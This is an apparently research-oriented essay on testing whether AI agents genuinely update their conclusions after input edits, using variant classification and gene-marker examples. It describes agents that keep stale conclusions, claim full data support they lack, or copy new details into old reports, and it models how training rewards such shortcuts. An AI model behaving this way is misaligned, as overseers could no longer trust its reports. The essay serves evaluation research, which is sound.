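A long chain of steps can hide almost every change made inside it. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, inserted random values deep inside long arithmetic expressions, and 99.7% of the outputs did not change. A computer had evolved those expressions, so they are an extreme case, not a guide to ordinary software. None of these rates applies directly to AI agents, but an agent's analysis can also be long and end in one of a few possible answers. An unchanged conclusion is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent's work was good or bad.

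### Tests that distinguish a justified conclusion from a template

The easiest test is to recompute the answer independently. A tester who has a reference calculation for the edited file has already done this. If the calculation gives the old conclusion, the agent was right to keep it, though an agent filling in a template would also have given the correct conclusion. If the calculation gives a different conclusion, the file does not support the agent's answer, unless the agent used another defensible method.

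The tester can then check the intermediate claims that must change. If the agent reports "block 219" and "0 of 118,900 copies" after the switch to c.655C>T, it worked out the new protein effect and looked up the new frequency. If it reports the old values, it did neither. If only one value is new, it repeated only part of the analysis. Even two correct values don't prove that the classification depends on them, because an agent could find both and then write the classification it always writes.

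To test that dependence, the tester can enlarge the edit until it crosses a threshold. Suppose an agent calls a variant benign at a frequency of 8% and again at 6%. Both answers are right, but an agent that calls every variant benign would give them too. The tester can continue with otherwise similar variants at 4% and 1%, where BA1 no longer applies:

- If the agent stops applying BA1 between 6% and 4%, its use of the criterion depends on the frequency in roughly the right way.
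- If it stops only at 1%, it responds to the frequency but uses the wrong threshold.
- If it never stops, the frequency has no visible effect on the criterion.

The tester should compare the classification with the reference calculation at each frequency, since other criteria may also change. Edits at 5.1% and 4.9% would locate the threshold more precisely, but the tester could then mistake a single misread digit for a wrong rule.

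When two pieces of evidence are each sufficient, editing one of them should change nothing. The tester then has to remove the other supporting evidence as well. Suppose the population table shows the common variant at 8% in population A and 7% in population B, and that either figure is enough for BA1:

| Population A | Population B | Does BA1 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7% | yes |
| 1% | 7% | yes |
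| 8% | 1% | yes |
| 1% | 1% | no |

An agent that drops BA1 only when both frequencies are 1% is using the evidence correctly. If it drops BA1 as soon as A falls, it has probably overlooked B. If it applies BA1 in all four rows, its conclusion must come from something other than the two frequencies, such as a template, prior knowledge or a habit of calling variants benign. Testing only the first two rows would not distinguish this agent from one that uses the evidence correctly.

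Finally, the tester can ask the agent why its conclusion stayed the same, preferably after it has submitted its report, so that the question does not prompt a more careful analysis. A good answer gives reasons that the tester can check. For c.655C>T, the reasons would be that the cut at block 219 is still far from the end of a 600-block protein and that none of the 118,900 gene copies has the variant. "The variant is probably damaging" is uninformative because it could apply to almost any variant. If the values are correct and the rules lead from them to the conclusion, the conclusion can be justified. The agent may still have thought of the justification only when asked, so this test cannot replace the further edits. A false reason is more informative, because it means that the agent either did not do the analysis or cannot report it accurately.

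### When an expert would distrust the data

The most serious objection to these tests is that an expert should not trust every data file. If a dataset showed PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, as the most typical gene of the cells lining blood vessels, a biologist would suspect a labelling error before doubting the textbook marker, PECAM1. An agent that still answers PECAM1 after the test swaps the two genes may be showing good judgement, but the test would count this as a failure.

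The wording of the question strengthens the objection. The question, which Zhang and Li took from a benchmark, is which marker "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". The original researchers used PECAM1, and editing a copy of their data does not change that. An agent that answers PECAM1 is right about the study, even though the edited file it was given supports PAX7.

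How much to distrust a file depends on how certain the earlier knowledge is. Suppose an expert is 99.9% sure that PECAM1 is the right marker and considers PAX7 the only alternative. Suppose also that 1% of files contain an error, and make the generous assumption that every such error would produce exactly this swap. The odds in favour of PECAM1 are then

(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 10

or about 10 to 1, so the expert should keep the old answer. But if the question is which of two cell types is more common in a sample, the expert may be only 60% sure beforehand. The odds become (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.4 × 0.99), or about 66 to 1 in favour of the data.

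If agents kept their answers because they reasonably distrusted the flips, they should follow nearly all flips that look biologically ordinary. The Claude agents followed only 67% of those, compared with 61% overall, and Zhang and Li see this small difference as evidence against the distrust explanation.

The agents look better when the results are broken down by question. The 67% comes from only seven questions, all on the proportions of cell types. The agents followed the flip in every run on four of them, in 67% of runs on one and in no run on the other two. On one of those two, they never kept the old answer either, and that question has a second defensible analysis. Across all seven, they kept the old answer in about 19% of runs, compared with 36% on the other eleven questions, where the edits changed the activity of particular genes. We would expect this difference if implausible data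 made agents more reluctant to change their answer. But it could also be chance, because there are so few questions and nine of the twelve runs that kept the old answer on the seven came from a single question.

When the gene names were hidden, the agents followed 93% of flips, so they were able to do the analysis. But without the names, an expert would have no reason to distrust the data. An unchanged conclusion when the names are visible could therefore reflect either careful distrust of the data or an answer from memory.

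Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, which is the better evidence against the objection. An expert who overrules the data should say so, because a reader can't assess a doubt that the report leaves out. Agents also rarely abstained after a flip, choosing the insufficient-data option in only 6% of the runs that offered it. This is weaker evidence, because the flipped data were sufficient to support an answer and an agent that distrusted them might still have preferred its own answer.

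Two cases show the difference between stating a doubt and justifying it. When Sonnet 5 dismissed the column for the rod-cell gene RHO as mislabelled, it reported the gene's activity as about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods. A reader can check this conclusion by looking at other rod genes. If those are still most active in the cells labelled as rods, an error in one column is plausible. In a question about cells called matrix fibroblasts, Opus 5.5 found the gene HES1 active in only 1% of them but chose it anyway because it had ruled out the other options. It acknowledged that the data did not support this answer, but gave no reason to think the data were wrong. Zhang and Li also object that agents distrust only the evidence that contradicts the expected answer.

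An agent may have good reason to distrust an edited input that contradicts what it already knows. A tester can avoid much of this problem by asking what the supplied files show and by editing facts that nobody could know in advance, such as which variant a particular patient has. If the file for S-104 now lists c.703G>A, the agent has no established knowledge that contradicts it, so distrust is not a good reason to keep "likely pathogenic". Distrust could be reasonable if the tester gave a false frequency for a well-known harmless variant in a real gene.

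### What agents report about their evidence

Agents' reports of how far the data support their answer also bear on the objection. After a flip, agents claimed full support in 13% of the runs that kept the old answer (about six runs), compared with 84% of the runs that followed the flip. Distrust of the data cannot justify those six or so runs, because an agent that rejects the data should not claim that they fully support its answer. In the other 87% of runs that kept the old answer, the agent reported partial support, no support or uncertainty. This is consistent with distrust, but also with answering from memory or by elimination.

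A confidence score is less useful here, because mean confidence fell only from 90 on the original files to 77 after a flip. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of errors in models' reasoning, calls stated confidence uninformative and recommends monitoring the model's internal state instead. The tester should therefore ask whether the data support the conclusion as a separate question from how confident the agent is.

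*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that requiring an agent to withdraw every conclusion it rates as poorly supported can make the agent worse. In the paper's invented example, an agent receives warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, and its self-assessment judges 920 of them correctly. The agent also has an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound, which the self-assessment cannot use. In 101 cases the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and in 57 of those the reasoning was sound. Withdrawing all 101 would remove 44 bad conclusions but also 57 good ones.

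The argument assumes that the agent has such a signal, which Agolli acknowledges no study has shown for a current system. Still, it supports a sensible rule for ordinary use, where nobody knows the right answer. If an agent keeps a conclusion but reports weak support for it, someone should check the conclusion before acting on it. In a test with a known answer, the tester can check it immediately.

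### Reaching a decision

Some results leave the question open, and the tester should record them as "cannot tell" instead of forcing them into a pass or a fail:

| Does the edited input support the old conclusion? | What else the tester finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The intermediate claims are correct, and the conclusion changes when a further edit requires it | Justified |
| Yes | The intermediate claims are correct, but the tester has tried no further edit | Correct, but cannot tell whether it depends on the evidence |
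| Yes | Intermediate claims that should have changed still describe the old input | Correct by coincidence, not justified |
| Yes | The report contains no intermediate claims | Cannot tell: ask for them or try a flip edit |
| No | The report states the conflict, and its reason for distrusting the data passes a check | Justified distrust, counted separately |
| No | The report states the conflict, but nobody can check the reason | Cannot tell |
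| No | The report does not mention the conflict, or its reason is false | Not justified |
| The edit removed the evidence needed to decide | The report states what is missing and labels the answer as a guess | Unsupported, but honestly reported |
| The edit removed the evidence needed to decide | The report presents the old conclusion as a finding | Not justified |
| Competent analysts could disagree | Any result | Cannot tell: leave the case out of the score |

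## Find the step where the change stopped

When an agent keeps a conclusion that the edited input no longer supports, the fix depends on where the change was lost between the file and the report. An agent that never opened the population table needs a different fix from one that found the 8% figure but misapplied the rule.

The report alone only partly shows where the change stopped. In the shallow report on the common variant, c.703G>A, only the variant's name is new. The agent had everything it needed to work out the protein effect and the frequency, so those two steps certainly failed. But an agent that believes the variant cuts the protein short and is absent from the population is right to apply PVS1 and PM2 and conclude "likely pathogenic". The four later steps may therefore work perfectly or may also be broken, and the tester can't know which until those steps receive the right inputs.

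### Replay each step with correct inputs

To find out, the tester gives each step the correct post-edit results of the steps before it, runs it and sees whether its own result updates. A step that fails with correct inputs is a break. The dependency graph shows which results each step needs, and the expected-change list supplies their values. An invented agent might respond like this:

| Step | What the tester supplies | Correct result | Agent's result in the replay |
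|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Effect on protein | c.703G>A, gene sequence | one block swapped at 235 | correct |
| 4. Frequency | c.703G>A, population table | 8% of copies | correct |
| 5. Criteria met | correct claims 3 and 4, rulebook | BA1 | correct |
| 6. Classification | BA1, rulebook | benign | correct |
| 7. Follow-up | benign | none | confirm, seek more evidence |
| 8. Relatives | benign | no reason to test | correct |

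The replay shows that the change stopped at claim 7, which the report could not reveal. The agent recommends confirming the variant even when its input includes "benign", perhaps because it ends every report with that recommendation.

The agent got claims 3 and 4 wrong in the original run and right in the replay, with the same inputs both times. It can evidently look up a frequency when asked, but it did not do so unprompted. So if a step failed in the original run despite having correct inputs, passing the replay does not rule it out as the step where the change stopped.

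The tester can pose each step as a fresh question that contains only the inputs, or restore the agent to the moment before the step, with its whole history, and correct the earlier results in that history. The fresh question takes little compute and tests whether the model can do the step at all. The restored run tests whether the agent does it in the middle of a long job. If the agent passes the first test but fails the second, something in its history is probably interfering, such as an old value elsewhere in its notes.

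### How to restore a run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give a careful procedure for restored runs. Their aim was to score how well models diagnose the failures of other agents, which were handling refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. To test a proposed correction at step t, they:

1. rerun every recorded action before step t and check that each observation matches the recorded one exactly
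2. replace the agent's action at step t with the corrected one
3. let the same agent continue alone to the end, five times
4. do all this again with the agent's original action in place of the correction, as a placebo
5. subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's

In symbols, with k continuations, the effect of replacing the original action aₜ with a′ is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

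where Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the correction and in one of five after the placebo, the effect is 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, the correction would get credit for successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second attempt. Canale and Soulis also discarded failures that the placebo alone repaired more than 20% of the time. For the genetic report, the tester would correct an earlier result instead of an action, and count a success when the next claim matches the expected-change list.

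Exact restoration is easy in a simulated shop. It is harder for an agent that analyses data, which may also depend on a random seed, a variable in memory or a file that an earlier step wrote. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats deciding which reconstructed contexts are fit for later analysis as a separate problem. If the recorded commands no longer give the recorded outputs, the tester should fix the mismatch first or fall back on fresh questions.

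Easier methods give weaker evidence. A tester could rerun the whole task with one thing changed, but *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that later steps may then diverge for unrelated reasons. Many researchers instead have a person or a model read the finished transcript and name the faulty step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises this practice, citing a study that labelled more than 3,100 runs without resuming any of them from an intermediate state. Such labels can also be easy to guess. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always blaming the last step matched the labels 67 to 96% of the time. In their own experiment, where a diagnosis counted only if it repaired the run, forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

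The choice of runs to replay also affects the result. It is tempting to use only those in which the agent was right on the original file. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what this does. They changed one intermediate value in each of 1,000 arithmetic problems and had a program compute the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 gave that answer in 50.7% of all cases, but in 58.1% of the cases where it had solved the original problem. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original and A be 1 if it followed the edit. The difference between the two rates is then

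Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

so it disappears only if the two successes are uncorrelated. Here they were correlated, partly because problems with fewer operations were easier on both counts. A tester who drops the failed originals may therefore drop the runs with the most breaks.

### Halving the search

Replaying every step is practical for six claims, but the failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps. If an agent reports only its conclusion, the tester also can't see which intermediate result went wrong first. Programmers face the same problem when they look for the change that broke a program, and they solve it by halving the range of possible changes with each test.

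Suppose an agent reports only the classification and the advice, and its only fault is that it never looks up the frequency. The tester first supplies the correct criteria, BA1, and lets the agent finish. The classification and advice are correct, so the break is in claims 3 to 5. Next, the tester supplies the correct protein effect and frequency. The report is correct again, so the criteria step works. Finally, the tester supplies the frequency alone, and the report is still correct, so the missing frequency was the cause. This took three tests instead of six. For a chain of n steps with a single break, halving takes about log₂ n tests, or seven for a run of 66 steps.

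The method assumes a single break. The invented agent in the table skipped both lookups and also had a faulty follow-up step. When the tester supplies BA1 to that agent, the classification and the advice to relatives are correct but the follow-up is wrong, so the search moves to claims 6 to 8. The tester supplies "benign", sees the follow-up fail again and stops after two tests, having found a real break but never tested the lookups. If someone then repairs the follow-up step, the agent will still call the variant "likely pathogenic".

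Halving can also miss a break even when there is only one. If the agent gets the protein effect wrong but finds the 8% allele frequency, the variant is still benign under BA1, so a search that checks only the conclusion won't find the error.

A reasonable compromise is to use binary search to find a faulty step, repair it, rerun the whole analysis, and repeat until the report is correct. Replaying every step is better when the chain is short or the first repair doesn't help. Some failures may need several repairs at once. For five of the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA*, none of the 13 models proposed a single-action correction that worked, although they may have missed one.

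### Four kinds of break

Once the tester has found the step, the transcript and the replay together usually show what went wrong there:

| Break | In the transcript | In the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Never read | the agent does not open the population table | the later steps work once the tester supplies 8% |
| Read but not used | the table row with 8% appears, but the reasoning about criteria ignores it | the criteria update when the tester puts 8% directly into the question |
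| Used wrongly | the agent mentions 8% but applies the wrong rule or miscalculates | the step fails even as a fresh question with correct inputs |
| Dropped from the report | the notes contain "benign", but the report contains "likely pathogenic" | every step works except writing the report |

"Read but not used" covers several situations. *Beyond Skill Evolution* classifies the ways an agent's information can fail as missing, degraded, buried or polluted. In those terms, a frequency would be degraded if the agent's own summary shortened it to "population data checked", buried if it sat among thousands of table rows, and polluted if it appeared next to the old "0 of 120,400".

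Different models tend to fail at different steps. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave twelve open models problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, and inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of each model's reasoning. A model passed if the argument had some effect and the model explained every later change of position. The models failed in 49.7% of the scored cases. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral often failed at once, by contradicting the inserted argument without saying what was wrong with it. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families more often failed late, when their reasoning had settled on one answer and their explanation or final answer gave another. These late failures correspond to an agent dropping a result from its report. A model that returns to the right answer without explaining why also fails, so the failure rate is not an error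 rate.

### When the agent has the result but not its consequence

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) isolated the step from an intermediate result to the final answer. They chose four tasks in which the model first writes a structure, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true items. Exactly one grade is therefore correct after any edit to the rubric.

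The researchers tested twelve open models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They first checked whether each model's answer followed from its own structure. Then they edited the structure, left the original question in place and asked for the answer again. These are the averages over the twelve models, where the last column counts a case only if the answer fitted the structure both times:

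| Task | Structure | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | true/false rubric | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Fact-checking claims | answers to yes/no questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Checking statements against a table | database query | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Predicting what code returns | list of variable values at each step | 0.46 | 0.23 |

For fact-checking, the paper itself gives averages of 0.72 and 0.49, which match its results without the largest model. With or without that model, about a third of the answers that fitted the structure before the edit failed to follow it afterwards. Consistency before the edit was weak evidence that the models used the structure. They averaged 82% on the task without a structure, so the structure and the answer could agree simply because both were right.

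Somov and colleagues then gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule. The model only had to pass the structure to the tool, whose output counted as the model's answer. The gap between the two measures fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. The models could nearly always pass on the edited structure, which suggests that much of the original failure was in working out what the structure implied. That is plausible for the rubrics, where a small model has to add up the weights of six to eight items without a calculator. Two of the smallest models, Gemma 2 2B and Falcon 3 3B, still had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18 on the rubrics with the tool, perhaps because they struggled to write a correct tool call.

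Difficulty in calculation is probably only part of the explanation, because the tool also stops the model from overruling the structure. The fact-checking rule combines at most seven yes-or-no answers, which is an easy calculation, and Somov and colleagues suggest that the models tended to keep a verdict they had already chosen. On the code task, the largest model, Qwen3 235B, had the highest consistency before the edit (0.74) but scored only 0.16 on both counts. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.26 to 0.13. A model that is good at code can compute the output directly from the function and ignore the edited list of values.

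The models also followed edits that made a correct structure incorrect more often than edits that corrected an incorrect one. Replay corrects incorrect results, so models may follow its edits less often than they would in a test that introduces errors.

These rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, because nine of the twelve models had 14 billion parameters or fewer and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode.

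### Evidence that looks ignored

A transcript can make one kind of failure look like another. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that looks like "read but not used" and found by replay that it was mostly a different kind.

Each simulated network had 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes, switch on external signals and observe three readouts. It had to name the fault before it could try a treatment. Seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, each worked on 60 networks. Restoring the readouts was much easier than finding the cause. Opus restored the readouts in all 20 networks of medium difficulty but scored only 55% on diagnosis.

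In 43 of the 60 networks, some other fault would have produced the same initial symptoms, and at least one available experiment could rule it out. The agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these networks, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments afterwards, so they had time to use the result. The 91% somewhat overstates how often an agent had a result that ruled out its own diagnosis, because an experiment counted if it ruled out any one of the alternatives, and the agent may have named a different wrong fault.

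To find the break, Gogleva and colleagues took one real session for each of the 43 networks and cut the log just before the diagnosis. All seven models read the same logs, with less and less help:

| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate faults and the readout each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| The full log, two candidate faults and the readouts each predicts for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
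| The full log and two candidate faults | 0.51–0.74 |
| The full log only | 0.37–0.77 |

Accuracy stayed high when the models had to find the decisive result in the full log, but fell sharply when they had to work out for themselves what result each fault would produce. The weakest models did little better at this than guessing between the two candidates. Because the models did not know what the evidence implied, telling them to pay more attention to it would probably not have helped. Someone reading the original transcripts might have given that advice, because they would have concluded that the agents ignored their evidence.

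Qwen 3.5's result does not fit this account, because it scored 0.53 with two candidates but 0.77 when it had to name the fault unaided. A model that can name the fault should be able to pick it out of two, so the two-candidate question must have caused some of the errors. Nearly all the logs came from sessions by Opus 4.6, but a repeat with logs from Qwen showed the same drop, from 0.84–0.95 with predictions to 0.37–0.72 without.

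*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the simulated world, has a starker example. A signal that is stuck on can look like a gene that is stuck on. Agents can tell them apart by switching on the suspected signal, because nothing further happens if it is already on. In 56 sessions where a signal was at fault, agents ran this test 36 times before diagnosing, yet only one session earned any credit for its diagnosis, and that was half credit. According to a note added to the paper, software faults affected some of its results, so the numbers may change.

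### When prior knowledge gets in the way

An agent may also be able to do every step and still not let the result through. That seems to have happened on the ten questions where Zhang and Li hid the gene names. They replaced every name with a meaningless code, consistently in the data, the question, the options and the background text, so the evidence stayed the same:

| Claude agents on ten gene questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
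|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed a flip | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |
| Credit for the original answer after a withdrawal | 79% | 52% |

When the agents had the data, their accuracy hardly changed, so they did not need the names to do the analysis. The GPT agents responded similarly, and the effect remained after one question whose source study the models still recognised was removed.

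This is good evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data, though Zhang and Li do not claim it is the only cause, since hiding the names also removes other cues. The smaller improvement after withdrawals makes sense, because an agent can still rule out the other options without knowing the genes' names.

Gogleva and colleagues compared invented gene names with real human ones in 320 sessions on simulated networks and found that the names made no difference. The two results are compatible. The simulated networks were random, so the model had no answer to remember for a real gene. A familiar name seems to interfere only when the model associates it with an answer.

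### The limits of editing written reasoning

Replay changes text that the agent reads, often text that the agent wrote itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) explain in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that a changed answer does not establish that the original reasoning produced the original answer. The edit makes the transcript inconsistent, and the model may reread it and respond to the inconsistency. If the answer stays the same, the information may have reached it by a route inside the model that bypasses the written step.

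To see how much this matters, the researchers gave small Qwen models chains of two to six lookups among made-up words and had them write down the result of each lookup. In the ordinary test, they replaced one written result and let the model continue. In the other test, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each word) where it had written that result. The replacement activations came from a run in which the lookup had given a different result. In both tests, the model passed only if it reached the specific new answer that the change implied.

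Qwen3-4B did so after 88.2% of the text edits but only 76.9% of the internal ones. The gap was widest on the shortest chains, at about 20 points. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of internal edits fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so most of its written steps on long chains seem not to have affected the answer. Text edits may therefore overstate how much a model relies on what it writes. Part of the gap could come from the internal method, since even replacing the activations for the underlying fact changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Both models are much smaller than those behind current agents, and the tester can't make internal edits to a closed model.

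An unchanged answer is also ambiguous if the edit planted something false. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and observed that the agent often detected the contradiction and returned to its earlier answer. The audit was small and inconsistently reported, but the behaviour is plausible and desirable for users.

Replay avoids much of this trouble if the supplied results agree with the edited file, because an agent that distrusts the 8% and looks it up again will find 8%. But when a step passes, the tester can't tell whether it used the supplied value or worked it out again. In either case, a failed step still shows where the change stopped.

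Changing files and tool results is also safer than changing the agent's private reasoning. When Han and colleagues tried to insert reasoning into closed models, the models often treated it as a message from the user.

### Match the remedy to the break

If the agent never read the evidence, the instructions can require a population lookup, and the software can reject a report when the log contains no lookup. Shorter inputs may also help. Most of the models in Turk's study did better after reading the patient's chart one section at a time.

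If the agent read the evidence but did not use it, the tester should find out why before choosing a remedy. When prior knowledge is the likely cause, the tester can run the analysis twice, once with names visible and once with them hidden. If the answers differ, a person should look at the evidence. Hiding the names permanently would be a mistake in many fields, because an agent that can't recognise a gene can't notice that someone has mislabelled it.

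When the agent doesn't see what the evidence implies, it can write down what result each possible conclusion would predict, and only then look at the actual result. In the G1 case, it would note that a disease-causing variant should be rare, and then look up the frequency. In the networks of Gogleva and colleagues, the models were bad at making such predictions, so a simulation or a specialist may have to supply them. The agents there also named the right fault in 71% of the sessions in which they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Requiring tests in both directions would be worthwhile, though agents that already suspected the right component may have tested it more thoroughly.

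If the agent used the evidence wrongly and the rule is fixed, a script should apply the rule. For example, a script could take a frequency and return whether BA1 applies. Its log would also show which frequency the agent passed, and if that was 0, the change was lost before the script ran. Stronger instructions are a poor substitute for a script. When Somov and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth, its score on both counts rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for the rubrics but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 for fact-checking. Training helped more than instructions on some tasks.

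If the agent reached the right result but left it out of the report, the software can copy the classification from the stored result, or reject any report whose classification doesn't match the stored one. The advice needs the same check, because an agent could write "benign" and still recommend testing the relatives.

Testing remedies one at a time can mislead when there are two breaks. Suppose an agent skips the frequency lookup and also misapplies BA1. Forcing the lookup does not help, because the agent then mishandles the 8%. Adding the script does not help either, because the script receives a frequency of 0. The agent reaches "benign" only with both remedies, so a tester who tried each alone would discard both. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit between interacting steps with Shapley values, which average the improvement from adding each remedy over every possible order.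 Here, whichever remedy is added second produces the whole improvement, so each gets half the credit.

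## Keep the test useful when agents are rewarded for passing it

Developers who can find these failures will probably want to reward agents for avoiding them, by training on the test scores or releasing the version that scores highest. But both methods favour anything that raises the score, including shortcuts the test does not detect.

### When redoing the analysis pays

Suppose passing the test is worth w to the agent. Redoing the whole analysis after an edit costs c in time and computation, while copying the new detail into an old report costs only e. The check catches a copied report with probability q and wrongly fails an honest one with probability f. A failed report earns nothing, so the average payoffs are:

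- reanalysis: w(1 − f) − c
- copying: w(1 − q) − e

Reanalysis pays at least as well as copying when

q − f ≥ (c − e)/w

With w = 10, c = 4, e = 1 and f = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.3, so the check has to catch at least 40% of copied reports. At 40%, copying and reanalysis both earn 5. A check for visible change catches almost no copied reports (q is near zero), because the copied name is a visible change. Copying then earns about 9, while reanalysis earns at most 6, even if the check never fails an honest report.

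Making reanalysis easier can help, as can better detection. A script that looks up the frequency and applies the rules might cut the effort of reanalysis from 4 to 2, and the check would then need to catch only 20% of copied reports. But if careless edits produce faulty test files that raise f to 0.3, the check has to catch 60%.

The model assumes that the agent responds only to its average payoff, that q and f stay the same from run to run, and, least realistically, that the agent does either all the work or none of it.

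### Skipping part of the work

The G1 report has six dependent claims besides the variant's name. Suppose that after the switch to the common variant, an agent updates four of them but pastes in its old advice on follow-up and relatives. A tester who always checks the frequency and the classification will never notice the pasted claims. If the tester instead picks two of the six claims at random, the chance of missing both pasted ones is 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.4, so the tester catches the agent with probability 0.6. This assumes that the agent can't predict which claims the tester will pick, and that checking a pasted claim always exposes it.

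Whether a detection rate of 0.6 is enough depends on how much work the agent avoids. Copying everything saves 3. If each claim accounts for an equal share, pasting two saves 1, and a detection rate of 0.2 is enough to remove the incentive. But suppose working out the effect on the protein accounts for 2.5 of the 3. The agent then gains by skipping that step alone unless the check catches it at least 35% of the time, and two random picks out of six catch it only 33% of the time. The tester should therefore favor claims that take more work when choosing which to check.

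Economists study the same problem in tax audits and law enforcement, where rare inspections with heavy penalties can deter as well as frequent inspections with light ones. If a failed report also brings a penalty p, then w + p replaces w in the condition above. A penalty of 10 lowers the required detection rate from 40% to 25%. But honest agents are also penalized whenever the check wrongly fails them. In this example, a penalty above 50 makes the expected payoff of honest work negative, so an agent that can decline the task or answer "cannot tell" would do better to choose one of those options every time.

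### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why rewarding the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no reward. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Their example is teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. The theory can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

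It is easy to measure whether an agent's output names the new variant, but hard to measure whether the agent redid the analysis. Leaving the check for visible change out of the reward and using it only to look for problems would be like paying a fixed wage. The comparison is limited because, in the theory, fixed wages work when people will do some of the unmeasured work anyway. A model in training has that tendency only if its earlier training or the rest of the reward supports it.

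### Training needs no deliberate choice

An agent can end up copying without ever weighing the payoffs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Let p be the probability that the model redoes the analysis, R₁ its average reward when it does and R₂ its average reward when it copies. The overall average is J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂. If θ is the log-odds of p, then

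dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

Training adjusts θ to raise J, so it makes copying more likely whenever copying scores higher on average. The factor p(1 − p) makes a rare behaviour slow to become common even when it scores better. If the model redoes the analysis in only 1% of attempts, the gradient towards redoing it is about 25 times smaller than at 50%.

Time and computation affect training only if the reward penalises their use, for instance through a limit on length. Even without a penalty, copying has an advantage because a long analysis offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the model gets the analysis right in 70% of attempts, and the check passes 90% of correct reports and no incorrect ones. Reanalysis then succeeds 63% of the time, and training favours copying unless the check catches more than 37% of copied reports.

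### What one model learned from training on edits

Somov and colleagues trained two models to follow edits, though they edited the checklist or other structure that the model writes before its answer, not the model's input. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The better answer followed from the edited structure, and the worse one stubbornly kept the original conclusion. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over three training runs:

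| Task | Accuracy | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| Fact-checking claims | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Checking statements against a table | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Predicting what code returns | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |

On fact-checking, the model became much more accurate, and its verdicts nearly always agreed with its own checklist, but it got no better at following an edited checklist, which was what the training rewarded. Ordinary runs alone would not have shown this failure. It may have happened because some training pairs contained corrected checklists, for which the preferred verdict is also the true one. A model could do well on those pairs by learning to give true verdicts without using the checklist.

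The improvement on chemistry grading is also less clear than it looks, because most of the gain in the last column came from better agreement before any edit. Among answers that fitted the rubric, the share that also followed the edit rose from 83% before training (0.52/0.63) to 85% afterwards (0.73/0.86). The grades did not become more accurate, presumably because the model still filled in the rubric wrongly.

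The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved by only 1 to 3 points on three of the tasks. It gained 12 points on the code task, but its score there varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 14 points) that the gain may be due to chance. Both models are small, and nobody edited their data files, so the results are only indirect evidence about how training would affect a large agent.

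### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

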